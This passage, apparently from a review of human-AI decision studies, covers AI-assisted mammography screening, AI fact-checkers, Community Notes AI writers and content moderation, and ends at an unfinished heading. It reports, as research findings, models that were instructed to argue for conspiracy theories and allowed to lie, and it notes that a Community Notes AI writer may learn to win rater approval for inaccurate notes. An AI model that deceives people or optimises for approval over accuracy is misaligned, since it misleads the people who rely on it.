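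A more recent randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used an outcome that overdiagnosis cannot improve. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that an AI examined mammograms that radiologists had cleared and picked out women at high risk. Among 1,315 of these women, the researchers compared those who had an additional MRI scan with those who did not. Over 27 months they counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. There were 4.8 failures per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without it.

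The AI had selected the women in both groups, so the randomized comparison tests the MRI scan, not the AI. But the women who had no MRI provide some evidence about the AI. Their interval cancer rate was at least 19.4 per 1,000, since that was the reported reduction with MRI, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 under double reading in MASAI. The two trials differ in sites and follow-up, but a gap this large suggests that the AI could identify women who were unusually likely to be diagnosed with cancer after a clear result.

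### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, was more than four times the size of MASAI but did not randomise anyone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use either their ordinary software or an AI viewer made by Vara, a company that employed some of the paper's authors. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists submitted their report from the AI viewer.

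The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged scans quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. The AI group therefore contained more scans that were probably healthy. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and had to change their analysis plan.

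To solve this, they estimated the probability that each scan would be read with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to the kinds of scans that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. Suppose one pair of radiologists reads 900 normal scans with AI and 100 without it. Each of the 900 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the 100 a weight of 0.9, so each group counts as 90 scans.

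| | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recall was 2.5% lower (6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls, and a smaller share of the recalled women had cancer. The reversal must come mainly from differences between radiologists, with those who recall many women probably using the AI more. The normal tags can't explain it, because a group with more normal scans should have had fewer recalls.

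Eisemann and colleagues found the same increase in detection when they adjusted for age, breast density and screening round as well. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which a made-up intervention should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. They take this as a sign that no bias remains, but the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias two-thirds as large as the reported gain is still possible.

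Some selection bias could easily have remained after the adjustment. The tag has only two values, and the scans without a "normal" tag range from slightly unusual to plainly cancerous. If radiologists switched to their ordinary software for the most worrying of these, the control group would still have too many cancers and the AI would look worse than it is. Other habits could have favoured the AI. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning participants at random before anyone read their scans.

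Overdiagnosis is also a bigger concern in PRAIM. Ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000. The 7.8% rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The paper has no data on interval cancers, and Eisemann and colleagues expect to need two to three years of follow-up.

### What a comparison of whole workflows leaves open

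MASAI changed several things at once. Most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the radiologists saw risk scores, could turn on the AI's marks and had instructions about scans with the top 1% of scores. The trial compares this whole package with double reading, which is the comparison a screening programme needs when choosing between them. It can't show how much the marks helped radiologists, or whether the scores alone would have done as well.

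The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top-risk group, despite the instruction, so they did not obey the AI automatically. They may also have got better at using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that detection rose by about 20% among the first 80,033 women, compared with 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned from the test results of the women they recalled, although chance could also explain the change.

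PRAIM directly recorded how radiologists responded to the AI's alerts. If a radiologist using the AI viewer cleared a scan that the AI had rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would have missed these cancers without the alerts, but the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Later cancers among those women would give a minimum figure for under-reliance on the AI.

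Neither study had a group in which the AI worked alone, so neither can show complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which radiologists and an AI assessed the same mammograms, did test the AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), and the AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09).

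MASAI's 29% increase in detection is unusually high. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screenings and found almost no difference in detection between AI-supported and ordinary double reading (a ratio of 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Some programmes also find more cancers by recalling more women. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a Spanish study in which radiologists never saw the scans that the AI classified as low-risk. Detection rose by 15%, but so did recalls, and a programme might get some of that increase without AI by telling its radiologists to recall women more readily.

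More evidence will come from a programme in England that began in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Finding an equivalent of the interval cancer

A platform that checks ages could randomly assign accounts to reviewers with or without AI assistance, then count how many of the accounts left open later turn out to belong to children. This would work better than counting interval cancers in one respect, because a birth date shows how old someone was on the day of the review, while a tumour found 18 months after a mammogram may not have existed at the time.

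The later evidence is hard to get. It would have to cover accounts that reviewers left open, do so equally often in both groups, and come from somebody who doesn't know what the AI or the reviewer decided. Appeals don't cover open accounts, because only people whose accounts were closed have a reason to appeal. An identity check that users undergo later for an unrelated purpose would come closer, but it would miss children who never undergo one. If such discoveries were as rare as interval cancers, at fewer than two per 1,000 cases, the platform would need a trial about as large as MASAI.

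Content moderation has an equivalent of a later cancer diagnosis only where the rule concerns a fact that can surface later. If a moderator clears an advertisement and buyers then report that the seller took their money and disappeared, those reports are evidence of a missed scam. No comparable evidence will emerge to show whether a sarcastic post was harassment. A platform could count how many targets of such posts later close their accounts, but that would measure harm, and a post can cause harm without breaking the rule.

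## Fact-checking experiments

Fact-checkers seldom have to wait two years to learn the right answer, as screening programmes do, because the answers to many factual questions are already on record. They have to find a reliable source and judge whether it supports the claim. People still disagree about claims that are only roughly right or that experts dispute, so an answer key for fact-checking also depends on who made it.

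In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several forms of hybrid review at Google DeepMind. AI developers rely on people to judge their systems' output, and the team wanted to know how people can keep doing this when an AI checker is already more accurate than they are.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The test set consisted of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Reviewers decided whether each sentence was accurate. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, stated that certain nutrients fertilise algae.

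The AI checker was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the team had trained on worked examples by human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each and picked out word-for-word quotations. It then explained whether the quotations supported each claim and rated the whole sentence.

The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and kept the outputs that followed the required format, about 33 on average. The most common rating became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs with that rating became its confidence. If 20 of 33 outputs rate a sentence accurate and 13 rate it inaccurate, the answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 61%. This confidence measures consistency, so a mistake the checker made every time would get a confidence of 100%. In this test, though, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to how often it was right.

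The human reviewers were 475 online workers with no special training in fact-checking. They could search the web, and each sentence got five or six ratings.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual workers | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of workers | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI where confident, majority of unassisted workers elsewhere | 89.3% |
| AI where confident, majority of workers with AI-gathered evidence elsewhere | 91.3% |

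In an appendix, Jain and colleagues report 84.7% for the same majority vote and do not explain the difference. Both figures are below the AI's.

For the routing in the last two rows, the AI decided every sentence when its confidence was above 62%, and people decided the other 280. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of unassisted workers was right 71.3% of the time. This difference of about 30 sentences accounts for the whole 1.6-point gain over the AI alone. Routing also beat the workers, so the result shows complementarity, unlike the average result in the 2024 meta-analysis of mostly advice-giving systems.

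### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences even though it had done worse on them than people had. They formed ten new groups, averaging 72 workers each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output.

| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI rated correctly | Sentences the AI rated wrongly |
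|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two AI outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

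The quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Workers who saw them still had to reach their own conclusion. Jain and colleagues also point out that the AI may have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. If so, the quotations would be useful even on sentences it rated wrongly.

When workers saw the verdict together with the reasoning or the confidence score, they over-relied on the AI. The verdict alone also lowered accuracy on sentences the AI had rated wrongly, but that drop could be due to chance. Workers who saw the two opposing arguments did not over-rely on the AI, perhaps because they ignored the arguments. This group had twice as much text to read as any other.

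The evidence for the quotations is weaker than it looks in the table. Their advantage over no help has a p-value of 0.023, which is not very strong for the best of nine comparisons. There is much stronger evidence that workers relied too much on verdicts shown with reasoning (p < 0.001). A bonus that doubled workers' pay if they got at least 80% right made no clear difference to overall accuracy, and workers who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did worse where the AI was wrong.

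The best form of help depends on how often the AI is right about the sentences people check. Reasoning and verdicts added about 15 points when the AI was right and subtracted about 16 when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancel on sentences where the AI is right only 60% of the time. If workers reacted the same way to the full set, where the AI is right 87.7% of the time, reasoning and verdicts would add about 11 points and quotations about seven. A company that tested its interface on ordinary cases might therefore choose reasoning and verdicts, then send its reviewers only difficult cases, on which quotations work better.

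### Earlier experiments with wrong advice

Researchers already knew that a confident wrong verdict can do harm. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 online workers claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Workers who saw only the claims got 59% right. Those who also read an explanation by ChatGPT got 74%, and those who read passages from Wikipedia got 73% but took two and a half times as long.

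ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. On the rest, workers who read its explanations were right only 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw only the claim and 54% for those who read the passages. Across all claims, workers who read the explanations did much better than those who saw only the claim, but they did not beat ChatGPT alone. Showing workers an argument for each side reduced their over-reliance on ChatGPT, but they did no better than workers who read the passages.

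In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. The study measured discernment, which for belief is the share of true headlines people believe minus the share of false headlines they believe.

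ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it confirmed three, called four false and was unsure about 13. Participants who saw these verdicts were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than those who saw none. Their belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by about 13 percentage points, and their belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by nine. Both wrong and unsure verdicts therefore did harm. Uncertain predictions had a similar effect in the chest X-ray experiment.

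Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT had confirmed hardly any of those headlines, so the comparison mainly shows how much is lost by using a poor checker. Both experiments used GPT-3.5, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind.

Better models may be just as persuasive when they are wrong as when they are right. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Several frontier models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. The researchers told the models which side to take and allowed them to lie, so the experiment shows how much models can sway people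 but does not show how often an honest checker misleads them.

### How practice changed the result

The 91.3% in DeepMind's study came from a further round, in which workers saw the search results and quotations. Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so they opened this round to everyone who had taken part before. They compared these votes with the unassisted votes from the first wave, when the workers were new to the task. The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% therefore combines the effects of the evidence and of practice, as they acknowledge.

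In the ten groups that worked in parallel, which allow a cleaner estimate, the quotations added six points on the 280 sentences, or less than one point on the full set.

In the final wave, Jain and colleagues again tested assisted and unassisted workers from the same pool, who now had more practice. Unassisted individuals' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing with their majority vote reached 90.3%, still better than the AI alone. Routing with workers who saw the quotations reached 90.5%, so the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. The most directive form of assistance, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

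The AI had stayed the same throughout, but the workers had become better at the sentences on which it was unsure. Its help could therefore improve their accuracy less, and following it was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" for this reason. A company that tests an interface on newly hired reviewers may have to test it again a few months later.

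Routing helped in both waves, but evidence added a further benefit only among less practised workers. So 90.3% is a better estimate than 91.3% of what routing achieves with experienced reviewers, although both figures depend on the same answer key.

### How the answer key was made

Three people from a pool trained in fact-checking rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating became the "golden" label. The team dropped sentences that any of the three thought needed no checking. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate. People from a different pool wrote the AI's training examples, so the AI is less likely to have learned the raters' habits.

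Jain and colleagues do not state whether the three raters saw any output from the AI checker. If they did, the key would favour the AI, and the result for routing would be more convincing because people beat the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences despite that bias. The key could also favour the online workers, because they and the raters were all people searching the web and may have tended to misread the same sentences in the same way.

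The AI decides the other 1,638 sentences whether or not people are involved, so only labels on the 280 can affect the comparison between routing and the AI alone. Routing with unassisted workers beat the AI alone by about 30 sentences. Correcting a wrong label can reduce that lead by two, because the workers lose a correct answer and the AI gains one. If all the errors favoured the workers, 15 wrong labels, or 5% of the 280, could therefore account for the entire gain. The AI's own outputs were most divided on these 280 sentences, and human raters probably found many of them difficult too. Jain and colleagues do not report how often the three raters disagreed.

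The key also has no category for a disputed answer. Online workers could rate a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but the analysis counted both as "inaccurate". Suppose that historians disagree about the date of a battle and Gemini gives one of the dates. A worker who rates the sentence "disputed" is correct, but is marked right only if at least two of the three raters chose "inaccurate". "Unsupported" also differs from "inaccurate", since a true sentence may have no source that anyone can find. Workers who said they could not confidently assess a sentence were always marked wrong, while the AI always gave one of the two scorable answers. This rule may explain some of the measured gap between people and the AI.

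Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on the same 1,918 sentences they used for scoring. A threshold chosen this way will usually do a little worse on new sentences. They acknowledge this, and the difference is probably small, because a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. In the last wave, they tested the threshold with new ratings, but on the same sentences.

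### When to automate, assist or delegate

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reached similar conclusions with a different method. They wanted to find the best division of labour without testing every possible one. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.

The method relies on a single curve, V(x), which is the share of correct decisions by people who see the AI's stated probability x that a statement is true. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false", so its best accuracy is the larger of the two. The AI should decide alone wherever this accuracy is higher than V(x), and people should decide everywhere else.

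To measure the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements from FEVEROUS, a public database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers converted its raw scores into probabilities by checking how often statements with similar scores were true according to the database. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied the AI's answer. A second experiment with new participants compared five arrangements.

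| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People always see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People see one of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides where confident, unassisted people decide the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides where confident, people who see its probability decide the rest | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's probability improved on humans alone by 3.4 points but did not achieve complementarity. Routing beat both people and the AI, and adding assistance to routing gained only 0.2 points more, which could easily be chance. DeepMind's practised workers also gained 0.2 points from evidence. In the experiment with probabilities, the reason for the small gain is fairly plain, since reviewers learn almost nothing from a probability near 50%. They could in principle learn more from quotations from sources.

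People failed to benefit from confident predictions mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. By contrast, the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment appeared to give the AI too little weight without overrating their own readings. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true, but this did little damage to their accuracy.

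The three researchers also checked the answer key on a random sample of 50 statements. They disagreed with the database's label on three and found too little information to settle another three. They consider this error rate low, and for many purposes it is, but a key that is wrong on 6% of statements can bias a comparison by up to 12 points, which is more than routing's 1.6-point advantage over the AI alone.

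Errors in the answer key matter more as the AI improves. The August 2026 revision adds GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, which agreed with the database on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The researchers examined 20 of the disagreements and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If those 20 are typical, Sol was marked wrong on about 8% of statements because the label was wrong or ambiguous, and on only about 5% because Sol made a mistake. Like discrepant analysis, this check could not find mistakes that Sol and the database share.

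Agarwal and colleagues use the curve they measured with GPT-4o to predict that the best arrangement with Sol would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would beat Sol alone by only 0.4 points. Showing people Sol's probability and letting them decide everything would give 83.0%, worse than Sol alone. No participants worked with Sol, so these predictions hold only if people would respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to the same one from GPT-4o. Even if they would, an advantage of 0.4 points is far too small to confirm using a key with this many doubtful labels.

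### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Social networks carry far more claims than trained raters can check. In Community Notes, the system used by X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

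X's algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

It estimates all of these quantities, including the viewpoint scale, from past ratings. In practice, the scale follows the political left and right. If only right-leaning contributors like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the helpfulness score stays low. The score rises when both sides like the note, because the last term cannot account for that pattern. Notes above a certain score become public.

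Since September 2025, X has let AI systems write notes too, labeled as AI-written. People still do all the rating. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. The AI appeared to do worse, with 13.1% of its notes becoming public compared with 18.0% of the human ones.

AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so most human notes came first and collected more than twice as many ratings. Because the scoring algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero, Li and Bakker looked at individual ratings. Contributors near the political centre rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was smaller towards both extremes, especially on the right. Among contributors who had rated every note on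 a post, the AI's notes also had slightly higher helpfulness scores, but were not clearly more likely to qualify for publication.

Contributors can also tick reasons for their ratings. They credited the AI's notes with better sources and more neutral language. Among ratings that were at least partly critical, contributors called the note incorrect in 24.0% of those on AI notes and 22.6% of those on human notes, which is no clear difference. In these critical ratings, they were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary (37% compared with 26%), often because the AI had corrected a joke. The ratings therefore depend in large part on tone, sourcing and whether a note was needed.

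X's own AI writer works on a much larger scale. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that became public, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. One of its two writing models learned from data on which notes contributors had found helpful. Other models discard drafts they predict are unlikely to succeed, and another deletes published drafts whose first few ratings look bad.

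Miller and colleagues then judge the system mainly by how many of its notes contributors find helpful. Contributors give new ratings to these notes, so the system is not scored on its own training labels. But if contributors on both sides tend to approve a certain kind of inaccurate note, the AI will have learned to write such notes and will score well for them. The rise in helpful notes is good evidence that the AI has become better at satisfying contributors, but much weaker evidence that it has become more accurate.

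X has also tried combining people and AI on a single note, with an AI drafting it, contributors suggesting changes and the AI revising it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of such notes up to May 2026. The final versions scored higher than the first drafts, and the gains were clearest when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes became public, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

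The lower figures for collaborative notes may reflect who rated them and which posts they covered, rather than people and AI being less accurate together than either is alone. The median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, the minimum the algorithm needs to score a note, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Three-quarters of the posts had attracted no other note, so they may also have been harder to check or less widely seen. De and colleagues found that the people who rated these notes were more politically polarised than other contributors, which makes agreement harder to reach.

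Agreement across political lines protects against notes that persuade only the side they flatter. It doesn't protect against mistakes that both sides share, and an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it or too few people rate it. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That result is reassuring, but it covers notes that people wrote before X admitted AI writers, on a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. It also doesn't measure how many accurate notes never became public.

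## Content moderation, where the label is itself a judgement

In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a Facebook video of a politician addressing Pakistan's parliament. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said conditions would not improve until 50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges and 50 bureaucrats were hanged. Between June and September, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times as a possible violation. Human reviewers looked at two of the resulting reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second decided the post broke the rule against inciting violence.

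The outlet belonged to a Meta programme that gives certain accounts an extra review, so the post stayed up while Meta's policy and subject specialists considered it. They found no violation. Meta then referred the case to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. The Board agreed with the specialists in *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). Experts told the Board that Pakistani politicians often use highly charged language. The politician had also included himself among those who deserved to hang, and had compared the hangings to a mythical Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods. The Board concluded that the threat was figurative and that the outlet was informing the public, which the rule allows.

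If that ruling is the answer key, the second reviewer was wrong. But the Board does not explain why the two reviewers disagreed, and the reason affects what we can conclude from the key.

### A slip, an unclear rule or a clash of values

The second reviewer may have missed that the account belonged to a news outlet. An expert key can settle a slip like this, because the reviewer would probably accept the correction. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Highlights Lack of Clarity Around Rules on Content* describes what looks like a similar failure. Several reviewers passed a post accusing someone of blasphemy, although Meta's internal guidance explicitly covered people accused of blasphemy in Pakistan. Policy experts later found that the post broke the rules.

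Reviews are harder to score when the rule is unclear. In another case, two reviewers treated a news report about a terrorist organisation as "praise", which Meta prohibits. The Oversight Board decided that removing the post was wrong, but found the reviewers' reading understandable because Meta defined praise so broadly. Experts can decide what such a rule will mean in future, but using their decision to score earlier reviews penalises reviewers for not applying a clarification that didn't yet exist.

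The Pakistani case has a version of this problem. When the outlet posted the video, the exception for raising awareness appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, which the reviewers had. The Board applied a public version of the rule that took effect in December 2023, after both reviewers had decided. Outside researchers who built an answer key from the public rules of May 2023 would not have known about the exception.

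The reviewers may also have understood the speech and the rule the same way but disagreed about how much risk of violence to accept to protect political speech before an election. Meta referred the case because its commitments to free expression and safety conflicted. Experts can settle which decision Meta will enforce, and researchers can use that ruling as an answer key to measure whether reviewers follow it, but not to show that someone who gave more weight to safety made a factual mistake.

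### Experiments with moderators and ordinary users

There appears to be no published field experiment in which a platform randomly assigned live cases to moderators with and without AI help, then scored their decisions against an independent key. The nearest study with professionals is *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. They saw 800 posts with no added information, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison.

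Compared with humans working alone, the highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time, while the policy text saved none. Neither changed accuracy significantly.

Crowdworkers made the labels used to grade the professional moderators, even though, as Calabrese and colleagues point out, platforms treat moderators' own decisions as the ground truth. Without help, the moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%, but the moderator who scored 73% may have been applying Snapchat's policy more faithfully than the crowdworkers did.

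The explanations were also not real AI output, because the best available model was too inaccurate. The researchers instead adapted explanations from the same dataset as the key and added some deliberate errors. Every explanation implied a violation, which matched the key for 90% of the posts, so a moderator who always followed the explanations would have scored 90%. The shared source should have favoured the assisted moderators, so their lack of improvement suggests that they were not simply deferring to the explanations.

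More recent experiments have mostly tested other people or other kinds of help. In Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues' *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), 450 ordinary users reported illegal posts under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give users a way to report them. Users had to choose the relevant provision of German law and explain their choice. One group worked unaided, another saw one provision suggested by an AI with a reason, and a third saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers decided in advance which provisions were correct, and made the AI wrong on one of the two illegal posts shown to each assisted user.

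When the AI was wrong, users who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve users' explanations compared with no help, and sometimes made them worse. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong by design, the experiment can't show whether a normally accurate assistant would improve on humans alone. Some of the wrong answers were close to the correct one, such as suggesting the law on incitement for a post labelled hate speech in the answer key. Counting these as errors requires confidence about the boundary between the two offences.

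Park et al. (2025), in *HateBuffer*, tested software that softens hateful wording to protect reviewers. Average accuracy was similar across groups, but the changes to the text slowed reviewers down.

### When the AI's advice is the crowd's verdict

*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Fifty people judged 70 disputes each, half of them with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers actually wrote the suggestions, using verdicts and reasons from Dianping users who had voted on the same disputes.

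Li and colleagues tested whether signs of power swayed the judges. They added a single detail to one side's statement, such as an appeal to the platform's rules, a threat or an offer of compensation, and compared judgments of the original and altered disputes. Without suggestions, five kinds of added detail moved support towards the merchant. Some did so even when the customer cited a rule or made a threat.

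The suggestions reduced most of these shifts. When the text contained a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people who saw suggestions than among those who did not. But the suggestions strengthened the effect of citing a rule. People who saw them also tended to favour whichever side added a link to an outside authority, even when the link led nowhere, although the overall shift was towards merchants. The same test statistic appears for three different results in the paper, probably because of a copying error, so the exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain.

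This experiment had no answer key and did not measure accuracy. Scoring the judgments against the Dianping verdicts would have been circular because the suggestions contained those verdicts. Li and colleagues' measure of bias is useful because it needs no correct answer to each dispute, only the assumption that the added detail should not affect the decision. That assumption is reasonable for a dead link, but less clearly so for an offer of compensation, which may be a fair reason to think better of a merchant.

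### Letting people decide when to trust the AI

In an earlier experiment, people set the rules for routing. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 crowdworkers to choose keywords that marked where an AI's "toxic" labels could be trusted. The system then acted on a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the AI labelled it toxic. For comparison, some workers chose keywords for a filter that reported every matching comment without using the AI.

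On comments like those the AI had learned from, combining the AI with the keyword filter was more precise than using either alone. On unfamiliar comments from Reddit, the combination was more precise than the AI but not more precise than the keyword filter. Precision was judged against the toxicity labels in the two datasets. Lai and colleagues call the first result complementarity, but the human side consisted of keyword lists, so it does not show a gain over people who read each comment. Precision also leaves out the toxic comments that the system missed.

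Lai and colleagues had also run a version of the AI on a live Reddit community, where it reported comments to the moderators. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. This is only an anecdote, but the moderators were judging the AI by their own community's standards, which the datasets' labels could not represent.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models a different arrangement, in which people review the tweets that an AI ranks highest for likely hatefulness and early engagement. In the model, about 1,000 moderators could prevent much of the exposure to German hate speech, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. The AI's false alarms were mainly tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. The plan would work only if reviewers could reliably make that distinction, which no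 trial has tested.

### How Pinterest checks an AI labeller

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given rule. Every day the system draws a random sample weighted towards popular and risky-looking posts, then corrects for the weighting when it calculates prevalence. A language model labels the sample, and Pinterest uses these labels only to measure prevalence, not to remove content.

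The model must perform well enough on a "gold set" of posts labelled by policy specialists before Pinterest uses it. Pinterest also compares the model's prevalence estimates with majority votes of three human reviewers. People still review a random part of each daily sample, so they can find violations the model missed.

Even a small rate of false alarms can distort a rare label. If θ is the true prevalence, r the share of violations that the model catches and f the share of permitted content that it wrongly labels as violating, then

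measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ).

When the true prevalence θ and the false positive rate f are both 0.1% and recall r is 90%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. Pinterest can recover θ by subtracting f from the measured figure and dividing by r − f, but errors in the human labels used to estimate r and f carry over into the result.

Dobi and colleagues report that the false alarms are usually posts close to the policy line and rarely harmless. They count these as errors anyway, because the measurement has to follow the written policy. When a widely viewed post keeps being labelled as a violation, specialists decide whether the model is wrong, the policy is ambiguous or a new threat has appeared. If they find the policy ambiguous, it is clarified, so an unclear rule need not count as a reviewer's mistake.

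If the labelling model's true-positive rate r and false-positive rate f stay the same, a change in measured prevalence equals the true change multiplied by r − f, so it at least has the right sign. But r could fall if moderators began using an AI that misses the same violations as the labelling model. They would remove the violations that both models recognise and leave up more of those that both miss, so measured prevalence would fall by more than true prevalence. Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping the labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules.

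### The Bluesky benchmark

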